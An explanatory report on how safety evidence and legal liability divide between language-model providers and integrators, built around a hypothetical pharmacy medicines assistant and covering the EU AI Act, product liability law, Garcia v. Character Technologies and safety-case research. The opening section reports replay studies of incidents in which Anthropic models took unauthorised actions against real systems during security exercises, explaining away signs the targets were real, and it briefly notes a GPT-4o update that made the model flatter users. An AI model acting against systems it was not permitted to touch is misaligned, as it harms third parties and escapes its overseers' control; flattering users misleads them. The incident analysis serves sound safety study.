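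Replays with edited evidence changed the diagnosis. At one decision point, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 11 percent of runs, and clearer signs of the real internet raised that share to about 88 percent. The share of runs in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. An explicit statement that the system was real stopped it from continuing by the original route, but in 22 percent of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

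Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the task. The copies attributed 79 percent of the pieces to real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the signs, but during the task it mostly explained them away or ignored them.

The explanation differs between models. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. In unedited replays, the model engaged with the company's system about 69 percent of the time, and adding further evidence that the company was real barely changed this. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23 percent, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

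An internal research model had seemed more cautious because it stopped after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so relying on a single log would have greatly overstated its caution.

Changing the model's environment also made a large difference. When the research model had a permitted way to abandon an impossible task, it did so in every replay that started from the point where its assigned target had gone offline. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end the task eight times, but another misconfiguration prevented it.

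Anthropic then swapped the model in replays that began where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 percent of replays, the newer Mythos 5.1 in about 85 percent, and Opus 5 in 100 percent. In the research model's incident, however, Opus 5 almost never held back. These replays covered a single turn and placed each model in the middle of another model's work, so they are weak evidence of how each model would have behaved from the start.

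A training decision may be part of the explanation. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another version without them. The second version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake.

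The misconfiguration and the models' behaviour both contributed. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments, and a more cautious model might have stopped even in a misconfigured one. The misconfiguration can't explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. But nobody has measured all the combinations of model and environment under the same conditions, so any percentage split would be a guess.

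Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its models, but it was more critical of them in its revised account than in its first. It has also arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the incidents.

### What a capable model can be expected to notice

If a car maker mounts a camera behind dirty glass, the supplier can reply that the car maker broke an assumption of use. This defence is weaker for the provider of a capable model, because the model's input often contains evidence that an assumption is false. For example, the mother's message to the pharmacy mentions her daughter, and a leaflet for the wrong medicine has the wrong name at the top. A competent pharmacist would notice either, and it is reasonable to expect the same of a capable model. An unforeseen context therefore does not by itself rule out a fault in the model. Anthropic accepts this for its own models,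 writing that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail."

How far the expectation goes depends on what was in the input and what the model did with it. Replays can separate several possibilities.

| What the replays show | Where the weakness mainly lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The input contains no sign of the changed context | In the application, which has to obtain the missing fact | A father asks only for "the ibuprofen dose" |
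| The model misses the sign even when it sees it alone | In the model's knowledge or ability | A customer names a second medicine, and the model doesn't know that the two interact |
| The model recognises the sign alone but not during the task | In the model, with a contribution from the task | Mythos 5 explains away evidence of the real internet |
| The model recognises the sign during the task and goes ahead | In how the model acts on what it recognises | Opus 4.7 recognises a real company but does not check whether it has permission |

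In cases that fit the first row, the model may still be at fault, since it could ask a question when the input is incomplete. But an integrator who instructs it never to ask follow-up questions removes that protection. There is also a limit to how much a useful model can question its input. The mother's daughter might be 30 years old, and customers would soon stop using an assistant that questioned them about every detail.

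Even when a model can recognise a change of context, the application affects whether the model acts on that change. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, the model stopped in 90 percent of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40 percent if it came three turns earlier. The pharmacy chain might therefore do better to have its assistant check who the patient is just before giving a dose than to rely on an instruction at the start of the conversation. The chain would have to test this on its own assistant, because a short conversation about ibuprofen is very different from a security exercise lasting many hours.

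## Who is legally responsible for what?

When the pharmacy's assistant gives a wrong dose, engineers can replay the conversation to find out which part to repair, but the law determines who should have tested the assistant beforehand and who has to compensate the patient. Safety regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, requires companies to produce evidence of safety before anyone gets hurt. Liability law, such as the EU's new Product Liability Directive, determines who pays afterwards. A company can meet all its regulatory duties and still have to pay compensation.

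### Roles under the EU AI Act

The AI Act also calls an integrator a "provider", but of an AI system rather than a model. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The pharmacy chain is both a system provider and a deployer, because it built the assistant and runs it. The mother who asks about ibuprofen is neither a provider nor a deployer.

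| | Model provider | Integrator (system provider) | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All cases** | Document the model for integrators and authorities; adopt a copyright policy; summarise the training data | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | Few duties for ordinary uses |
| **Heavier duties** | For the most capable models: assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | For high-risk systems: manage risks, document and test the system, monitor it after release | For high-risk systems: follow the instructions for use, provide human oversight, monitor operation |

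In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) explains that a company remains the provider of its model when a customer builds an application on it. But if the company supplied the model outside the EU and clearly ruled out its use in the EU, an integrator who brings it to the EU anyway becomes the provider instead.

Real supply chains are often more complicated than these roles suggest, as CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out. One company might train the model, another might host it, and a third might build the assistant, while the pharmacy chain only adds its logo.

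An application is high-risk if the Act lists its use, as it does for recruitment and credit scoring, or if it is part of certain regulated products that need an outside safety assessment. The pharmacy's assistant may not be high-risk if it only repeats leaflets, but if it recommends doses for individual patients, it could count as a medical device and become high-risk.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Replacing the language model inside an application could well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must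 comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### What a model provider must tell integrators

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a provider to give integrators enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own legal duties. The provider must keep this information up to date but may protect trade secrets.

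artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the tasks the model is for and the kinds of system that can contain it
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the model's architecture, number of parameters, and input and output formats
- the instructions, infrastructure and tools that integration requires
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation

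This list contains no test results, failure rates or known weaknesses. The pharmacy chain would learn how much text the model can read at once, but not how often it confuses two antibiotics. Regulators can get more information, because Article 53 requires providers to document their evaluation results and supply them to regulators on request.

An integrator could reasonably argue that Article 53's general duty requires more than the listed items, because nobody can understand a model's limitations well without some test results. But a provider that supplies only those items can reply that lawmakers chose the minimum, and the exception for trade secrets gives it another reason to disclose no more.

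Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that permits only research, or requires extra permission above a certain number of users, does not count as open source.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency chapter, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, covers documentation for integrators and for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models.

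The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties under the chapter.

Providers who sign the Code agree to the principle that their assessments should cover, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the architecture of the systems that will contain the model, the other software in those systems and the computing power available when the model runs. Search tools and retrieved documents can make a model's answers less safe, so a provider that tested only the model on its own, knowing that customers would connect it to a search engine, would not be following this principle.

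The providers also recognise that cooperating with integrators is important and may involve agreements to share information. But they assess only systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four that the Code always includes: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. So the chapter doesn't cover errors such as the confused drug names.

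### When a company takes on another's role

A company that changes a product can inherit its maker's duties. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

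The last situation would arise if the pharmacy chain bought a general office chatbot and turned it into a dosing adviser that counts as a medical device. The chatbot's maker would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to help the chain. Under the 2026 amendment, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing.

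The maker can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must not turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. If many makers put this in their standard terms, integrators will rarely receive the information. Companies in the supply chain would at least know that they had no support for this use.

Another rule, which covers suppliers of parts, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amendment added "AI model" to the list of supplies, which makes clear that the rule covers language models. It also made breaches of both rules punishable by fines. Both rules start to apply at the same time as the other high-risk duties.

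Read literally, the requirement for a written agreement covers general-purpose models released as open source, although it exempts other open-source tools. A company that posts a model for anyone to download probably could not sign an agreement with every integrator who uses it.

### When fine-tuning makes an integrator a model provider

Separate rules apply to companies that modify the model itself. The European Commission treats an integrator as the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

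Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning the whole model leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so an integrator would need more than a third as much data as the original developer to exceed a third of the original compute. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), the integrator would need more than 5 trillion. A pharmacy chain that fine-tuned the model once on 100 million tokens of customer emails would use less than a thousandth of one percent of the original compute.

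An integrator that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added, though it takes on further duties if the original model poses systemic risk. The Commission accepts that few modifications cross the threshold today. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The threshold sensibly spares small companies paperwork, but it is a poor guide to whether old safety tests still apply. Even if the chain's fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals, the chain would still not have a model provider's duties.

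The guidelines similarly treat everything the original developer does after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's life cycle. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users would therefore not have created a new model in this legal sense, although it noticeably changed the model's behaviour. Providers have to update their documentation, but Annex XII does not list advance notice of such changes.

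### Liability after harm in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier products. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

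The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. A component can be intangible, and it can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A language model that runs on its provider's servers should therefore count as a component of the pharmacy's assistant. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how the maker presents the product, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and the needs of its intended users. A malfunction and a functional insufficiency can both be defects under this definition, so an integrator can't escape liability by showing that every part met its specification.

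The distinction still affects what a claimant has to prove. If a claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, the court presumes that the product was defective. A claimant hurt by a gap in the specification usually has to explain what level of safety a person was entitled to expect.

The maker of a product is liable even if the defect came from a component. The component's maker is also liable if a defect in the component made the product defective. Each can be liable for the full amount, so a patient could collect everything from the pharmacy chain, which could then seek a share from the provider under national law. A contract between the two companies can't limit what either owes the patient.

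The component's maker is not liable if it proves that the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions from the product's maker. This defence fits a parts supplier who builds to a customer's drawings. A system prompt is less clearly an instruction to the component's maker, because the integrator writes it for the model and the provider may never see it. But the prompt is part of the application's design, so the defence would probably cover a defect it caused.

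### Is a wrong dose a defective product?

The pharmacy chain might argue that its assistant only supplied information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper's tip about treating pain with grated horseradish. The tip said to leave the horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader was injured. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

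Recital 13 of the new directive preserves this idea by stating that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The same recital treats the developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

An injured patient could reply that the assistant isn't an e-book, because its software selects a leaflet and composes a new answer for each customer. This reply is strongest for the garbled answer, where the software damaged correct text, and weaker for the child's dose, where the assistant accurately repeated a leaflet that was right for adults. No court has yet decided such a case under the new directive.

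### The four cases of the medicines assistant

If a court accepts that the assistant is a product and that the wrong answer injured someone, the likely results are as follows.

| Case | The pharmacy chain | The model provider |
|---|---|---|
| **Garbled answer** | Liable, even though the fault was on the provider's servers | Liable, because its component was defective |
| **Wrong leaflet** | Liable | Probably not liable, because the model summarised what it received |
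| **Confused names** | Probably liable | Uncertain |
| **Child's dose** | Probably liable, because parents can be expected to ask | Probably not liable, because the defect lies in the application's design |

The provider would have trouble defending the garbled answer. A manufacturer can normally argue that a defect appeared only after the product went on sale, but not if the cause is software within its control, including an update.

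In the case of the wrong leaflet, a patient might still sue the provider because the model didn't detect the mismatch. The patient would have to persuade the court that people are entitled to expect a general-purpose model to detect such mismatches.

The confused drug names are as hard to classify in law as in engineering. If the provider advertised its model for medical work, people could reasonably expect it to tell two antibiotics apart. If the provider warned integrators to check every drug name, it could argue that the defect lay in the chain's decision to omit that check. The provider could also claim that nobody could have discovered the weakness, but this defence depends on the objective state of scientific knowledge, not on what the provider had tested. Researchers have now published studies of this exact error, so the defence would be hard to sustain for a new model. EU countries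 may also restrict it.

In the case of the child's dose, the chain might blame the mother for not giving her daughter's age. A court may reduce compensation because of a mistake by the injured person or by someone that person is responsible for. The injured person here is the four-year-old, who is not responsible for her mother. Read literally, the directive treats the mother as a third party, so her omission would not reduce her daughter's claim.

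Logs and test records can determine the outcome of such cases. Once a claimant presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

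The AI Act's duties affect liability because a court presumes that a product is defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If the assistant were high-risk and the chain had skipped the required risk assessment, an injured patient might need to prove little else about the defect. But meeting the requirements would not by itself protect the chain from liability.

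### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Many courts draw on a rule in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. Under this rule, a component's maker can be liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the product's design and this integration made the product defective.

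Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. On 21 May 2025, a federal court in Florida let most of her claims proceed. It treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. This resembles the distinction European law draws between software and information.

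Google argued that Garcia had not shown that the app contained any Google parts or that Google had substantially participated in integrating them. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the court disagreed because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had supplied technical infrastructure essential to running it. At this early stage, the court had to assume that her allegations were true, so it did not find that Google had done anything wrong. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson said that the company did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it".

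In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether Google was a component maker, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

The ruling may not extend to ordinary model providers. Goldman recounts in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Character.AI's technology originated at Google, which later licensed it, hired key engineers and provided cloud services. A provider that sells the pharmacy chain access to a model on standard terms has a much weaker connection to the assistant. If the provider's engineers had helped the chain design the assistant, its position would be closer to Google's. Either way, a patient could still argue that the model itself was defective.

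### Frontier AI laws in three states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models. The laws mostly require companies to disclose information before harm occurs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

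New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

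These laws do not apply to a pharmacy chain that only builds on someone else's model. California's safety frameworks concern catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so they do not cover a wrong dose of ibuprofen. Integrators can read what developers publish, but California's law gives them no right to obtain test results for their own use.

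### Compared with a car-parts supplier

The AI Act leaves cars almost entirely to separate vehicle legislation, which is to adopt similar requirements later. ISO 26262 and the contract with the car maker largely determine what a parts supplier hands over. ISO 26262 is a standard, not a law, but a car maker can make compliance a condition of purchase.

| What the customer receives | Car-parts supplier under ISO 26262 | Model provider under Annex XII | Maker of an AI system that a customer makes high-risk |
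|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditions of use** | Assumptions that must hold for the safety evidence to apply | Intended tasks and an acceptable use policy | Documentation sufficient to assess compliance |
| **Promised performance** | Guarantees that the supplier has tested | Not on the list | Not specifically required |
| **Ways to fail** | Remaining failures, listed in the safety manual | Not on the list | Known limitations and failure modes |
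| **Test access or results** | Results exchanged as agreed | Information about test data, but no results | Access for testing and validation |
| **Division of the safety work** | An interface agreement, if the two companies develop the part together | Not on the list | A general duty to cooperate |

The rule in the last column comes closest to automotive practice, but the maker can opt out, and it doesn't apply to companies that supply only a model. For those companies, the written agreement required for high-risk systems could serve the same purpose as an interface agreement. The two companies decide its contents, guided by the state of the art. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms.

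An acceptable use policy is also a poor substitute for assumptions of use. When a camera supplier specifies that its camera requires clean glass, the car maker knows what to check. A model provider may reduce its own liability by forbidding unsupervised medical advice, but the pharmacy chain doesn't learn from this how the model fails or how reliable it would be with a pharmacist checking its answers.

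## What would a workable division of responsibility and evidence look like?

The pharmacy chain and its model's provider each hold evidence that the other needs, and the law only partly requires them to share it. Several research groups have proposed ways to connect the two companies' evidence, but the proposals address different parts of the problem and none is complete.

### Turning a model's weaknesses into a product's hazards

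McDermid and colleagues suggest describing a general-purpose model's weaknesses as "deviation classes", general ways its behaviour can depart from what people intended. One example is distributional shift, where a model receives inputs unlike its training data. Engineers would then work out what each class means for a particular product. If a self-driving car moves from France to Germany, they would ask whether the road signs differ, and whether matching signs are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them. The pharmacy chain would ask whether its customers misspell drug names in ways that the provider's tests didn't cover.

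Providers could derive the classes from the red teaming and field tests they already run. But nobody has produced a usable list, and McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative. They also think the analysis would be intractable by hand, so they propose tools that inject simulated deviations into models.

The chain could use a simple form of injection now by replacing correct doses with those of another drug and counting how many of the swapped doses its filter catches. This would test the filter without waiting for real mistakes, although invented mistakes may be easier to catch than the model's own.

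### A safety case in modules

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides a safety case into four linked arguments. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded.

- The ethics argument covers how benefits and risks fall on different people.
- The system argument covers the hazards and safeguards of the whole product.
- The purpose-specific model argument covers a model trained and tested for a defined task, and follows AMLAS.
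- The general-purpose model argument covers the capabilities and safeguards of a model whose developer had no particular product in mind.

The pharmacy chain would naturally write the ethics and system arguments, and the provider would write the general-purpose one. Habli and colleagues suggest that the purpose-specific argument could cover retrieval, so the chain would justify its leaflet collection in that argument. The ethics argument includes a claim that no group bears only the risks. This claim is arguably false for an assistant built for adults if it sometimes gives adult doses for children.

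The links between the arguments let engineers trace a hazard to a technical cause. In one of the paper's examples, a model recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis. It recommended a large, sudden change of dose, which can be dangerous, in 35 percent of 2,160 cases, compared with 3 percent for clinicians. The researchers changed the training objective to penalize abrupt dose changes, adjusted the model's inputs and retrained it, and the rate fell to 8 percent. The pharmacy chain could trace a hazard to its provider's model in the same way, but it could not retrain the model.

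Integrators of closed models lack access to the model, so they depend more on choosing a suitable one and monitoring it in use. Feakins and colleagues ran into this limit when they wrote a safety argument for the voice-controlled car. The argument has goals for choosing the model, evaluating it and adding guardrails, but it remains incomplete, partly because it is unclear how the safety monitor would work. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) extends the BIG argument to integrators of closed models in safety-critical settings. It sets out open problems for both the model and the product, but an integrator who follows its advice still lacks access to the model.

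In a different paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the same three researchers (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) raise an objection to dividing safety cases at all. They criticise a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because the steps of development affect one another. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout development, not just because planes don't crash in tests.

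Habli co-wrote both this paper and the BIG argument, so the objection is presumably to modules without links, not to modules in general. It still implies that a provider's module should explain important training decisions as well as report test results. Integrators would want to know, for example, that Anthropic had dropped the impossible-task exercises from Mythos 5's training.

The York researchers also seem to disagree about who should challenge a safety case. McDermid and colleagues see merit in having a red team present regulators with an opposing "risk case". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that risk cases were invented to replace safety cases, and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected them. Habli co-wrote both papers. Writing defeaters into the safety case would provide some of the challenge that a risk case would.

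Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool, and call for case studies on real AI systems. Their pattern for general-purpose models is also new and has not had independent scrutiny.

### Contracts between parts, and a fallback

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Foundation Model Assurance Stack for vehicles and drones. The foundation model helps turn sensor data into an explicit description of objects and their positions, which other software can check. Each part of the stack has a contract that states its assumptions and guarantees. When an assumption fails, the part should report "unknown" instead of passing on a guess.

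While the vehicle operates, a monitor checks whether the conditions for relying on the learned controller still hold. If they don't, the system blocks unsafe actions or hands control to a simpler, verified controller that might brake or hover. The model can therefore be very capable without having unconditional authority over the vehicle.

The pharmacy's fallback could be a screen showing the leaflet and a pharmacist's phone number, which needs no language model. It would be less reliable than emergency braking, because a customer about to take more tablets may not read a leaflet. The chain would have to test the fallback too.

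Contracts can also reduce retesting. Zheng and colleagues argue that if an updated component meets the same obligations as the old one, engineers need not verify the whole system again. This works only if the contract covers everything the product relies on, including behavior that nobody specified, such as asking for a patient's age.

The proposal is a research agenda, and its open problems include writing the specifications, keeping the explicit description accurate and combining different kinds of evidence. It is also easier to write a contract for the distance to an obstacle than for a good answer to a worried parent.

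### Keeping to a contract and being safe

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) deals with AI agents that act through tools, such as a travel agent that books hotels. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. In the paper's example, the contract lets the agent spend up to 2,000 euros, send the client's passport only to the consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays commission to the agent's company but is rated 5, so no valid proof exists and the booking does not go through.

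The proof concerns the Airlock's records, not the world. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add two conditions. Fidelity means that the records describe the world correctly. Adequacy means that keeping to the contract is then enough for safety:

D(*w*, *s*) and C(*s*) ⇒ Safe(*w*)

Here D(*w*, *s*) means that the records *s* correctly describe the world *w*, and C(*s*) means that the records satisfy the contract. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates is inadequate, because an agent can meet every requirement and still book a useless trip.

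The pharmacy chain could adopt the rule that its assistant never displays more than the maximum dose for the recorded age. If a mother enters her own age instead of her daughter's, fidelity fails because the recorded age is then wrong. A rule that didn't mention age would fail on adequacy, as happened in the original case of the child's dose.

The parties can prove each assumption behind the guarantee, make a named party responsible for it, reduce the risk with tests or monitoring, or openly accept the risk. Before signing, they can record who is responsible for each remaining assumption, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails. Ciliberto and colleagues stress that a promise to answer for a failure does not replace evidence that the failure is unlikely.

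They have checked the core mathematics by computer, but have not yet evaluated whether people can write suitable contracts or whether agents can find the proofs in time. Health advice would be a hard case because many of its requirements are matters of judgement. The framework lets the parties appoint an "expert", which can be a language model, and treat its verdict as the truth, so the guarantee depends on that verdict being right.

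### Who supplies what, and who acts

The following table is a synthesis. It combines these proposals with automotive practice, and no single source recommends the whole division.

| Evidence | Provider | Integrator | Who acts if it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error rates by condition** | Measures them for different languages, topics and lengths of input | Repeats the key tests with its own documents and instructions | Integrator adds a check or narrows the use; provider corrects the published rate |
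| **Known limits** | Lists weaknesses from tests and customers' reports | Works out which could cause harm in its product | Provider warns all integrators; integrator adds safeguards |
| **Assumptions of use** | States the conditions in which its results hold | Shows that its product meets them and monitors them | Integrator switches to the fallback; provider revises unrealistic assumptions |
| **Notice of changes** | Announces changes to the model and its serving software, and keeps the old version available | Reruns its tests before switching | Integrator uses the fallback; provider restores the old version |
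| **Hazard analysis** | Describes how its model's failures could appear in typical products | Analyses its own product and sets limits on risk | Integrator suspends the affected use and revises the analysis |
| **End-to-end tests** | Gives access for testing and helps explain odd results | Tests the whole product with realistic users | Integrator repairs or withdraws the product; provider repairs faults in the model |
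| **Field reports** | Collects reports and looks for patterns across products | Records incidents and reports those that may involve the model | Integrator contains the problem; whoever controls the cause repairs it |

The integrator usually acts first, even when the provider is at fault, because it can stop its own product immediately. Acting first does not determine who pays. The provider also has to act because other products may have the same weakness.

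One entry might state the pharmacy's assumption that the model always receives the whole leaflet. The chain's software team would be responsible for it, and the evidence would be an automatic comparison of the retrieved text with the original. If the two differed, the assistant would show the leaflet and the pharmacist's number, and the team would investigate that day.

Notice of changes also matters in older industries. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes two integration failures behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing's control software changed without adequate review, and pilots lacked training to counter the resulting errors.

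Experience with end-to-end testing of AI products is more limited. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 search results up to late 2024 and found 58 publications on AI audits that treat integration as central. Nearly two-thirds of them proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one.

### A million questions about medicines

A calculation with invented numbers shows how to combine the two companies' evidence. Suppose customers ask the pharmacy's assistant 1,000,000 questions a year, 98 percent of them in contexts that the chain planned for. The model gets 0.5 percent of answers wrong. The chain's checks catch 90 percent of the wrong answers, and 10 percent of those they miss are hazardous. In the unplanned 2 percent, 1 percent of the correct answers are also hazardous, such as an accurate adult dose when the patient is a child.

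The expected number of hazardous answers is

*H* = *N*[*e*(1 − *c*)*h* + *u*(1 − *e*)*g*]

*N* is the number of questions, *e* the model's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the checks catch and *h* the share of the remaining errors that are hazardous. The share of questions from unplanned contexts is *u*, and *g* is the share of correct answers that are hazardous there. With these numbers,

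*H* = 1,000,000 × (0.005 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.995 × 0.01) = 50 + 199 = 249

About four-fifths of the hazardous answers are correct answers given in the wrong context. If the provider halves the model's error rate, about 225 hazardous answers remain. If the chain instead recognises 90 percent of the unplanned questions and sends them to a pharmacist, about 69 remain.

Other inputs reverse the result. If the model gets 2 percent of answers wrong and the checks catch only half of those errors, the model's errors cause 1,000 of the 1,196 hazardous answers, and improving the model helps more than screening.

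| Hazardous answers a year | 0.5% errors, checks catch 90% | 2% errors, checks catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 249 | 1,196 |
| Provider halves the error rate | 225 | 698 |
| Chain screens out 90% of unplanned questions | 69 | 1,002 |

Neither company can calculate *H* alone. The provider can publish error rates for various conditions, but the chain has to measure *e* with its own leaflets. It also has to test its checks to find *c* and study its logs to estimate *u*. Pharmacists have to review samples of answers to estimate *h* and *g*.

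The formula assumes that the model errs equally often in planned and unplanned contexts and that the checks work equally well in both. This is probably optimistic, because nobody designed or tested the assistant for the unplanned ones. *H* also counts hazardous answers rather than injuries, which will be fewer because some customers will notice the problem or ask someone else.

### When the model changes without notice

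Suppose an update lowers the model's error rate from 0.5 to 0.4 percent, but also makes its responses less likely to include a question about who will take the medicine. In unplanned contexts, the share of correct answers that are hazardous rises from 1 to 3 percent. The provider sees a better benchmark score even though the number of hazardous answers rises from 249 to about 638.

The chain may not learn that anything has changed. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of language models that companies sell as online services. They define "service integrity" partly as a limit on how far the service may differ from the model in the contract. For every question *x* in the customer's workload,

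D(S(*x*), M\*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

S(*x*) is the distribution of answers from the service, M\*(*x*) is the distribution from the promised model, and D measures the difference between them. Cryptography or special hardware can help enforce such a promise, but customers need the provider's cooperation to adopt any such mechanism that Zhou and colleagues reviewed. None of the seven groups of standards and regulations they compared covers service integrity from the customer's side. Buying through a reseller adds another company whose claims the customer can't easily verify.

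A contract that requires notice would help, but the chain also needs a test that doesn't depend on the provider's honesty. Each week it could ask the model 3,000 questions with known answers, drawn at random from a large collection. An error rate of 0.5 percent would produce about 15 mistakes on average. An alarm set at 25 mistakes would go off by chance about once in 90 weeks, and each weekly test would have about an 84 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the error rate.

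That test would miss the update in the example because the error rate fell. The chain therefore also needs test questions that leave out the patient's age, and a record of how often the assistant asks for it. Even if the weekly test caught the change, customers could receive about seven extra hazardous answers in the week before the test ran. Advance notice of updates is better because the chain can test a new version before any customer uses it.

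A provider can also withdraw a model altogether. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss affected more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form. The pharmacy's fallback should therefore not depend on the same provider.

### When the checker has the same blind spots

Many integrators use one language model to check another. McDermid and colleagues warn that two "different" models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. The problem could be worse if both are versions of one underlying model, with different instructions or fine-tuning.

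In the first calculation, the model makes 5,000 errors a year and the checks miss 500. Now suppose the checker shares a fifth of the model's errors. It misses all 1,000 of those, plus a tenth of the other 4,000, so 1,400 errors get through. Of these, 140 are hazardous, which raises *H* from 249 to 339. Even if the checker caught 99 percent of the errors it doesn't share, 104 hazardous errors would still get through, about twice the original estimate of 50.

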